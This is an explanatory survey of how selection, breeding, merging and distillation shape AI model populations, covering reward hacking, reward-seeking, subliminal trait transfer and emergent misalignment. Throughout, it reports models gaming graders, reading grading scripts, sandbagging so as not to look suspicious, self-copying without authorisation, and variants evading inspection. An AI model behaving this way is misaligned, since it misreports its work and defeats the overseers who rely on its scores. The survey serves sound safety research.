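A population without a breeder could also evolve traits that nobody wants. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armed forces will select for selfish AI agents. His argument has four steps:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will apply to them. Different users will adapt them to different purposes, and even agents trained from scratch will resemble earlier ones that used the same data and design.
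2. Competition will be intense enough for selection to overpower safety measures. A company that keeps a human in charge of every decision will lose to one that doesn't.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The conditions that make animals cooperate will not protect people. Animals help relatives and partners who can return the favour, but advanced AIs will share little with humans and need little from them.

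Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent that is inconvenient to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may earn more and attract more users. An agent can also spread by merely appearing useful, as a model does when it has memorised a leaderboard's questions.

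The second step is the weakest. Meeting Lewontin's conditions shows that selection happens, but not how strong it is or what it favours. In lecture slides, Hendrycks claims that natural selection "will dominate" the selection of the most influential AIs, but his supporting premise is only that it "may be a dominant force". He is more careful in the paper, where he says that the strength of selection depends on how fast AIs change, how much they vary and how fiercely their developers compete.

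### Dogs or wolves

The best-known reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be gentle by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeding can still be dangerous, as people also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

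Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argues that people who choose between AIs are often not free to choose the safest one. If a company has to pick the most competitive system to stay in business, competition determines the outcome even though a person makes the decision. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its agents, another can sell agents that are more selfish and more effective. Breeding therefore protects people only if most breeders want the same thing or somebody can make them comply.

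Boudry and Friederich also point out that engineers design much of the variation in AI. They can predict some effects of a change, make large leaps, and borrow ideas from competitors, so lineages mix and gradual selection has less influence. Design fits the shared changes among sibling models on Hugging Face better than random mutation does. But the value of designed variation depends on the designer's aim, and Boudry and Friederich think what gets kept matters more than where the variation comes from.

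Law and purchasing can also change what competition rewards. Boudry and Friederich's main example is aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who care about safety and regulators enforce standards. Hendrycks uses the same example to argue for regulating AI, noting that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years. They therefore disagree mainly about what will happen without new rules. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. The drift in licences is a small reason for caution, since unenforced rules seem to have had little effect on what people publish.

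The debate resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks uncontrolled evolution is further off than they suggest. He and Friederich had already agreed that AIs which copied themselves and competed without supervision would be a grave danger.

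Müller and colleagues, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), answer that breeding can fail even while people remain in control, because breeders judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of missing it. They add that making a system more useful tends to make it harder to control, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

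Public models fall between the two scenarios. People still decide which models to download, merge and publish, but they share no goal, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process in farming, where people kept their favourite animals and so changed the breed without planning to. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, on the *Evolvable AI* paper, recommends absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which is hardly possible for models that anyone can download. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more limited step, in which regulators would measure each system's ability to evolve, then use the result to decide which systems need controls.

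## When the score is selected instead of the reasoning

Even a breeder with complete control over which models get copied has to choose them by a score. If exploiting a weakness in the grader raises the score more than better reasoning does, selection will favour the exploit. Raising the score in a way its designer didn't intend is called reward hacking. Stricter selection can make it worse, and can even pick less skilled models than a more lenient rule would have. Most of the evidence comes from single models trained by reinforcement learning, and much less from bred populations of language models.

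### Evolved cheats

Researchers who evolve simulated creatures and computer programs met this problem decades ago, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects their stories. In the 1990s, Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that covered ground by falling over. GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving its code, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg evolved a program that returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

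These anecdotes are weak evidence of how often selection finds an exploit, but they establish that finding one doesn't require understanding the test. Random changes produced the exploits and selection kept them. A language model can also find exploits by reading about the grader or working out what it checks.

### A model with two traits

Suppose a variant's score $S$ is the sum of its true skill $T$ and the points $X$ it gains by exploiting the grader:

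$$S = T + X$$

The breeder sees only $S$. Skill follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points and is unrelated to exploitation.

In population 1, every variant exploits the grader to some degree, and $X$ is also normal, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the selected group's average score is $i$ standard deviations above the population's average, its average skill is above the population's by

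$$i\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_X^2}}$$

The formula for the gain from exploitation is the same, but with $\sigma_X^2$ in the numerator. Skill therefore accounts for 9/(9 + 2.25), or 80%, of the gain in score, no matter how strict the selection is.

In population 2, most variants don't exploit the grader, but one in 200 has an exploit worth 12 points. Only about one in 32,000 is 12 points more skilled than average. Exploitation now has the heavier tail, meaning that very large gains come from it much more often than from skill. The table shows how many points each selected group is above its population's average.

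| Share kept | Population 1, skill | Population 1, exploitation | Population 2, skill | Population 2, exploitation | Population 2, exploiters in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 3% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 1% | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 99.9% |

In population 2, keeping about 3% of the variants gives the most skilled group. With a stricter cut, the required score is so high that hardly any variant can reach it without the exploit, and a moderately skilled variant with the exploit outscores a very skilled one without it. If the exploit didn't exist, the top 0.1% would be 10.1 points more skilled than average instead of 4.2. RandOpt keeps the top 1% (50 of 5,000 variants).

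Skill starts to rise again at even stricter cuts, because the exploiters are now competing with each other. This recovery depends on the exploit having a fixed value. If a few exploits were worth far more than the rest, with no upper limit, the selected models' skill could fall back to the population's average.

The model also assumes that skill and exploitation are unrelated. Among language models, the more capable variants may also be better at finding exploits. Selection would then increase both, and the score couldn't be used to tell them apart. Human culture has a similar problem, since apprentices who copy the richest merchant may be copying someone who got rich by fraud.

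Selection can change any trait that correlates with the score, including traits the designer never considered. Soubki and colleagues tested this inside a single model. They trained it on GSM8K with a reward for correct answers and tracked features of its internal activity. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so a given text always produced the same feature values, and only selection among texts could change the average values. The Price equation accurately described how the features changed, although the reward didn't depend on them.

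### Language models that game their graders

In RandOpt's chemistry task, selection among a population of variants favoured guessing the most common type of reaction, which is a mild example of selecting the score instead of the reasoning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts through reinforcement learning, such as overclaiming that their answers were correct, copying text to do well on an automatic measure, or changing a score field they had access to. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed level or rose while the shortcut became more common, so someone watching only the score would not have noticed the problem. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

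The largest commercial models do this too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several recent cases. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

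### Does training make a model follow its grader?

A model can exploit a grader out of habit, without representing the grader, as the falling towers did. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted instead to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They call this reward-seeking. It is difficult to observe because a model trying to please its grader behaves the same as one trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

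They could have put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models often treat such a prompt as a test. One chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that this was what graders would reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones.
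2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks.

The second authority is essential because, in early trials where the documents described only one authority, models inferred that everyone else shared that authority's preference. A model that adopted the grader's style could then have been trying to please its users.

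Let $r_1$ be how often the model shows a habit when the grader wants it and the other authority wants the opposite, and let $r_2$ be how often it does so when the preferences are swapped. The measure is the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Using odds instead of percentages lets us compare a habit a model already shows 95% of the time with one it shows half the time. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

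They then applied it to checkpoints (saved stages) from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, using a version without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests and three features of coding style, later checkpoints favored the grader more over users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. Those gaps would probably have grown too if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better.

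In a more serious test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so documents about a grader that rewards task completion changed its behaviour little. The large change came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. This model can behave honestly, but whether it does depends heavily on what it expects to score well.

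Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and by 86 points after it was trained to cheat on tests.

The promise test compares only two checkpoints of a single run, and the trend is stronger on some coding tests than on others. On tests designed to provoke reasoning about graders, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, but their beliefs about the grader came to affect their actions more.

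The result may also not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which didn't find the effect. This was a course project and the models differ in many ways, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable problems isn't enough by itself to produce the effect.

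### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that spreading the same amount of computation over more varied tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as reward-seeking.

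An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests how this could happen. Each attempt at a task either reasons about the grader or relies on a method specific to that task. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that reason about the grader, and let $R_g$ and $R_l$ be the average rewards of the two kinds of attempt. With only two strategies, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(R_g - R_l)$$

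Reasoning about the grader becomes more common as long as it scores higher than the alternative. In the toy model, each strategy also improves with practice, and practice on one task can help on another. With enough training, either strategy could reach a perfect score, so the outcome depends on which gets ahead first.

Suppose a training run has $C$ attempts in total, divided equally among $M$ tasks. A method that works on only one task gets $C/M$ attempts' worth of practice. If practice on any other task is worth a fraction $c$ as much, a general strategy gets

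$$\frac{C}{M}\left[1 + c\,(M-1)\right]$$

With 1,000 attempts at one task, the specific method and the general strategy both get 1,000. If those attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks and $c = 0.5$, the specific method gets 10 and the general strategy gets 505. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could win even if it was very rare at the start, but the rarer it was, the more different tasks it needed.

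Checking an answer and trying a small case first are also general strategies, so more varied training should also favour the reasoning heuristics that a breeder wants. The argument doesn't establish which general strategy will benefit most. A reader commenting on the post also objects that knowing what a grader wants is of little use without the skill to produce it, so reward-seeking may not be worth learning if each task still requires its own methods. The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that practice at one strategy doesn't help with the other.

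### Do evolution strategies hack rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies (ES) are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. For each question they had a shortest correct answer $s$, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour, and the reward for an answer $y$ depended only on length:

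$$R = -\,\lvert \operatorname{len}(y) - \operatorname{len}(s) \rvert$$

Any three characters would earn as much as "Red", so this reward is easy to exploit. Some models trained with GRPO did so by answering with short strings of meaningless symbols. Qiu and colleagues could prevent this in GRPO by penalising drift, measured as the KL divergence between the trained model's outputs and the original model's. They used no such penalty with ES.

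The table gives averages over four runs per setting. The formula can't produce a reward above zero, so the published rewards must be on a different scale.

| Method | Weight of drift penalty | Reward | Drift | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none |
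| ES, less noise | – | 0.889 | 0.274 | none |
| ES, more noise | – | 0.919 | 0.813 | none |

The averages leave out the models that hacked the reward, which may be why GRPO seems to drift less without a penalty than with one.

The difference between the methods looks real, but there were only eight ES runs. Even if ES hacked this reward in 31% of runs, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no hacking in eight independent runs. The task is also unusual because its reward ignores whether the answer is right, and a verifier for mathematics has different weaknesses.

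Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to come across a symbol that happens to score well, and then reinforces it. ES always takes the most likely token, so a nonsense symbol can appear only if the noise in the weights makes it the favourite. The second is that ES effectively maximises the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of models:

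$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}_{\epsilon}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1, but only 10% of the models near the exploiting one also have it, and the rest earn 0.3. The neighbourhood averages 0.37. A model without the exploit that earns 0.8, with neighbours that do about as well, has a much higher average. A 2018 experiment that Qiu and colleagues cite supports the idea that ES tends to find such broad solutions. A network with 167,000 weights trained by ES was more robust to changes in its weights than one trained by estimating the slope of the reward at a single point.

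The second explanation covers only fragile exploits. If a habit such as guessing the most common answer survives small changes to the weights, nearby models also score well and ES does not select against it. Qiu and colleagues present their account of the mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Abdi and colleagues later compared forgetting under ES and GRPO but did not test for reward hacking. They found that ES damaged an older ability more than GRPO did, so ES's low drift on the short-answer task may not be typical.

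### Methods that keep the winners

Neither explanation is very reassuring about methods that copy individual winners. RandOpt, GENOME and population-based training score each variant at one exact point in weight space, so an exploit counts in full even if a small change to the weights would break it, and copying the file preserves it exactly.

Imagine a round of ES in which one of the 30 variants has found an exploit and the other 29 all score the same. The exploiter's score is then about 5.4 standard deviations above average, the most that any variant can reach in a group of 30. With Qiu and colleagues' settings for less noise ($\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\sigma = 0.001$), the update moves the weights this far towards the exploiter:

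$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{5.4}{30} \approx 0.09$$

That is only 9% of the way, and a fragile exploit probably doesn't work there. A breeder who keeps the top variant goes the whole way in one step. A large one-off search is also more likely to include a variant with an exploit. If one variant in 1,000 has one, a round of 30 has a 3% chance of including it, compared with 99% for RandOpt's 5,000. ES runs for hundreds of rounds, but the exploit has to reappear in many of them to have much effect.

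Rules that guard against lucky scores don't help here. Xu and colleagues required a clear margin before overwriting a weak variant, but an exploit worth 12 points easily produces that margin, so their rule would copy it at the first opportunity. Averaging the weights of a variant that has the exploit with those of one that doesn't may destroy a fragile exploit, but GENOME always keeps its top scorers unblended.

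Repeated selection also makes rare exploits common. In population 2, exploiters start as 0.5% of the population but make up 46% of the top 1%, so if the breeder copies that group, almost half of the next generation starts with the exploit. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised policy shaped only by what people reward. In each situation, how often the policy carries out a task converges to how often people reward the task there. By the same logic, if a grader couldn't detect a shortcut in some situations and always rewarded it there, the policy would end up always taking the shortcut in those situations.

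Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one case of a broader class of motives that aim at whatever training selects for. In a bred population, the aim would be to get copied. A variant with this motive would do well on the selection test in order to be copied, and its behaviour elsewhere would be hard to predict. The breeding experiments on small models show no sign of this, but they select on a few hundred questions for a few rounds and don't test for it.

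### Remedies

Testing on new questions exposes variants that won by luck, but it does little against exploits, because a variant that games the answer checker will game it on any question. Whoever selects the variants needs a second grader with different weaknesses. In the chemistry task, for example, one model always named the same reaction type and had 31.9% accuracy, but averaging its accuracy on each of the ten types would have given it 10%. Gan and Isola's lenient checker also served as a second grader by distinguishing improvements in answer format from newly solved problems.

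The breeder can also use a second grader. In population 2, suppose the breeder averages the scores of two graders and the exploit works on only one of them, so it adds 6 points instead of 12. Exploiters then make up 17% of the top 1% instead of 46%, and the group's gain in skill rises from 4.8 points to 7.3. Using the lower of the two scores would remove the exploit's advantage. But a second grader doesn't help if it shares the first one's weakness, which may well happen if both are language models trained on similar data.

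Several objectives work in a similar way. One is GRPO's drift penalty. When Qiu and colleagues gave it a high enough weight, the nonsense answers stopped, with no obvious loss of reward. But they expect the right weight to differ between problems, and finding it may take a long search. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly, by training models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. A program or model still has to judge whether an answer is truthful, and a variant can learn to satisfy that judge without being truthful.

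Changing the tests removes exploits that depend on a particular test, such as memorised answers, which is partly why Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard. It works less well against a model that looks for the grader each time. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it, and on tests designed to provoke reward-seeking they did this in up to a third of attempts. Keeping the grader out of the model's reach would stop this exploit, but the model could still guess correctly what the grader rewards.

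Weaker selection requires no extra work or second grader. In population 2, keeping 3% instead of 0.1% raises the skill gain from 4.2 points to 5.9, but in population 1 the same change would lower it from 9.0 to 6.1. The best cut-off depends on how common and valuable the exploits are, which the breeder doesn't know.

The last option is to inspect the winners before copying them. If inspection catches 90% of exploiters, their share of the top 1% in population 2 drops from 46% to 8%. Their share of the top 0.1% would still be 99%, because almost no honest variants score that high. Inspection therefore works much better with moderate selection.

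Reading a variant's solutions is the simplest form of inspection, but models don't always write down what they are doing. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Their method could also serve as an inspection, but it requires fine-tuning two copies of each variant on about 20 million tokens apiece. A breeder could do that for a few finalists, though hardly for thousands of candidates.

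If inspection decides which variants get copied, it becomes part of the fitness score, and selection can favour variants that pass without having the quality being inspected. Lehman and colleagues' collection describes a case in which Charles Ofria was evolving small self-copying programs and wanted to eliminate every mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed those that had sped up. The population evolved programs that did not copy when given the test's distinctive inputs but copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria then made the inputs look like ordinary ones, and the programs evolved to speed up at random, so some passed by chance. A breeder can reduce this risk by keeping at least one inspection out of selection and using it only to decide whether to trust the final result.

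## Unwanted traits that spread with useful ones

A trait can spread through a population without raising the score, as long as the variants that score well tend to have it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails also appeared. Breeding language models for reasoning might similarly make them more willing to answer harmful requests. Merging and distillation can pass unwanted traits between models, and narrow fine-tuning can create them. But the model-breeding experiments don't measure how closely such traits are linked to reasoning skill. Some defences lower reasoning performance almost not at all, while one kind of safety training lowered it by about 15 points.

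### The breeder's equation for several traits

Biologists predict such side effects with the multivariate breeder's equation:

$$\Delta\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{G}\boldsymbol{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ lists how much an extra unit of each trait raises relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. The matrix $\mathbf{G}$ describes the variation that offspring inherit, with the variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere.

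Suppose reasoning skill and an unwanted trait each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The breeder selects on skill with a strength of 0.4 and ignores the other trait:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Skill rises by 0.4 standard deviations and the unwanted trait by 0.2, even though the trait does not improve fitness. If $\mathbf{G}$ stayed the same for ten rounds, the unwanted trait would rise by 2 standard deviations. With a covariance of −0.5 it would fall by the same amount, so selection for skill can also remove unwanted traits. With a covariance of zero, the outcome depends on chance. If one of ten founders has the trait, there is about a one in ten chance that random copying will eventually spread it to the whole population.

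To estimate $\mathbf{G}$ for real models, a researcher would have to score many variants on reasoning problems and, with separate prompts, on each unwanted trait, such as the share of harmful requests a variant answers. If the true correlation is 0.5, an estimate from ten variants has a standard error of about 0.25, and one from 200 variants about 0.05. Each variant also needs repeated tests, because noise in the scores inflates the variances. If the breeder copies variants exactly, their children inherit all the variation that remains after removing this noise. If the breeder merges or distils them, the researcher has to measure the children too. The estimated $\mathbf{G}$ would hold only for one base model and one way of making variants, and selection would gradually change the true values.

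Soubki and colleagues showed in a single model how much the covariance matters. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer than when the hint suggested a different wrong one.

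Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, the effect was near zero. The sample question has four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. But following a hint that is right half the time does earn reward, so this trait is more like a shortcut than a by-product of selecting for something else, such as floppy ears in foxes bred for tameness.

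The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a similar approach to prediction. It reports that many safety-related behaviours are already present before reinforcement learning starts, but training can greatly change how common they are. The model's developers predicted these changes better by combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward, and they compared predicted with actual reward gains in 318 training runs. Such measurements could provide $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and part of $\mathbf{G}$ for a single model's outputs, but not for a population of variants.

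### Merging with an unsafe parent

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that the merged models inherited misalignment along with expertise. Later experiments show that the damage depends on which models are merged.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, made 120 merges from three models already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each merge added to one of these models the task vector of either a mathematics adapter or a public "uncensored" version that had lost its tendency to refuse. They used four merging methods and five mixing weights, then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers labelled it unsafe.

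Adding the uncensored version raised the share of harmful answers from 20% to as much as 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of merging method changed the rates by at most 3.5 points. The mathematics adapter did not make these two models less safe, and their apparent improvement came largely from errors in how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B already answered 48% of the requests, and either addition raised its rate to between 51% and 65%. A parent such as the mathematics adapter can therefore weaken refusals in one base model but not in another.

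The effect also depends on the mixing weight. The uncensored task vector raised Qwen's rate to 26% at a weight of 0.2 and to 46% at 0.6. In an equal blend of ten founders, each has a weight of 0.1, so one bad founder might do little damage at first. But if it also scored well on reasoning, selection would increase its share.

Even the base model can be an unsafe parent, because it hasn't had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with their base models. On a test of toxic text, safety scores fell to around the base models' level, about 43 to 60%, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. A blend of two networks can behave unlike either of them, so it could be less safe than the base model, although the paper argues that it can't be.

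### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can pass on a trait that never appears in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number in the right format and trained a student on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B.

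Their explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing their starting weights. Let $\delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let $J$ be the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If training penalises the squared difference between the outputs, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. Multiplying this change by $\delta$ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

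$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the data are about. So if the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, imitating its outputs on numbers will strengthen the trait in the student or leave it unchanged. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that this argument covers only a single step, and studies longer training in networks that recognise handwritten digits.

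In language models, the effect is often fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the rate was 50.4% with an adapter of rank 32, but only 1.0% with rank 2 and 22.0% with rank 256. The rank-32 student's rate was 12.9% when they tested it without the standing instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with low-rank training.

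However, low-rank training isn't always necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M, a small open model, after training all its weights. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common, using Pythia and another open family, OLMo. The table shows how many students ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than all the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

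| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

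Transfer was much weaker when the teacher and student had different base models, but it still occurred. Part of the signal is simpler than the theory suggests. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number, the Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the effect.

Most populations in the breeding experiments are variants of one base model, often low-rank adapters, and these conditions favour subliminal learning. This matters whenever variants train on each other's solutions, as when Gan and Isola distilled fifty noisy variants back into their original model, though they didn't test for hidden traits. Using a verifier to discard wrong answers wouldn't necessarily stop such traits from spreading. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that preferences for animals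 could pass through worked solutions to GSM8K problems.

Zhao and Zhong also tested how passing on one trait affects others. They used sets of 30 traits, such as favourite colours. For each trait, they trained a student on data from a teacher with that trait, then measured how every trait in the set changed. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still gained the most in a quarter of cases, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance. The resulting table resembles $\mathbf{G}$, but it measures what a teacher transmits, not how traits vary together in a population. None of the traits is a reasoning skill.

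### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour can change a model's behaviour in general. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect vanished when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

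*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result with Llama-3.3-70B. Training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered a separate honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even a rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment, but cautions that the measured rate can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that a drop in general ability can look like misalignment.

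One explanation is that the base model already contains a general "bad character" and strengthening it is an easy way to learn the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by identifying a small set of directions in the model's internal activity and removing them throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned this way made it broadly misaligned.

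It seems harder to avoid the effect by changing ordinary training settings. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* but found no strong examples of models that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned in general. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Narrow and broad misbehaviour may therefore vary together largely because of the base model, in which case breeding would not easily separate them.

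These experiments train on harmful examples, which a breeder selecting for correct mathematics wouldn't normally use. For such a breeder, the risk comes from founders that already have the trait and from variants that learn to cheat. Soubki and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment, so spreading an exploit might also spread other bad behaviour.

### Repairing or retraining a merged model

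Hammoud and colleagues treated safety as another skill to preserve when merging models. They generated examples of safe behaviour and of each parent model's expertise, then used these examples to choose how to combine the weights. They report that the merged models did well on both safety and the parents' areas of expertise.

Ma and colleagues instead removed the harmful part of a task vector before merging. They compared each model with a version that no longer tended to refuse to find the directions in weight space that affect refusal, then deleted those directions from the task vector. The table shows the results, in percentages, with the uncensored parent at a mixing weight of 0.6.

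| Model | Harmful answers before merging | After merging | After repaired merge | GSM8K, merged | GSM8K, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 80 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 69 | 71 |
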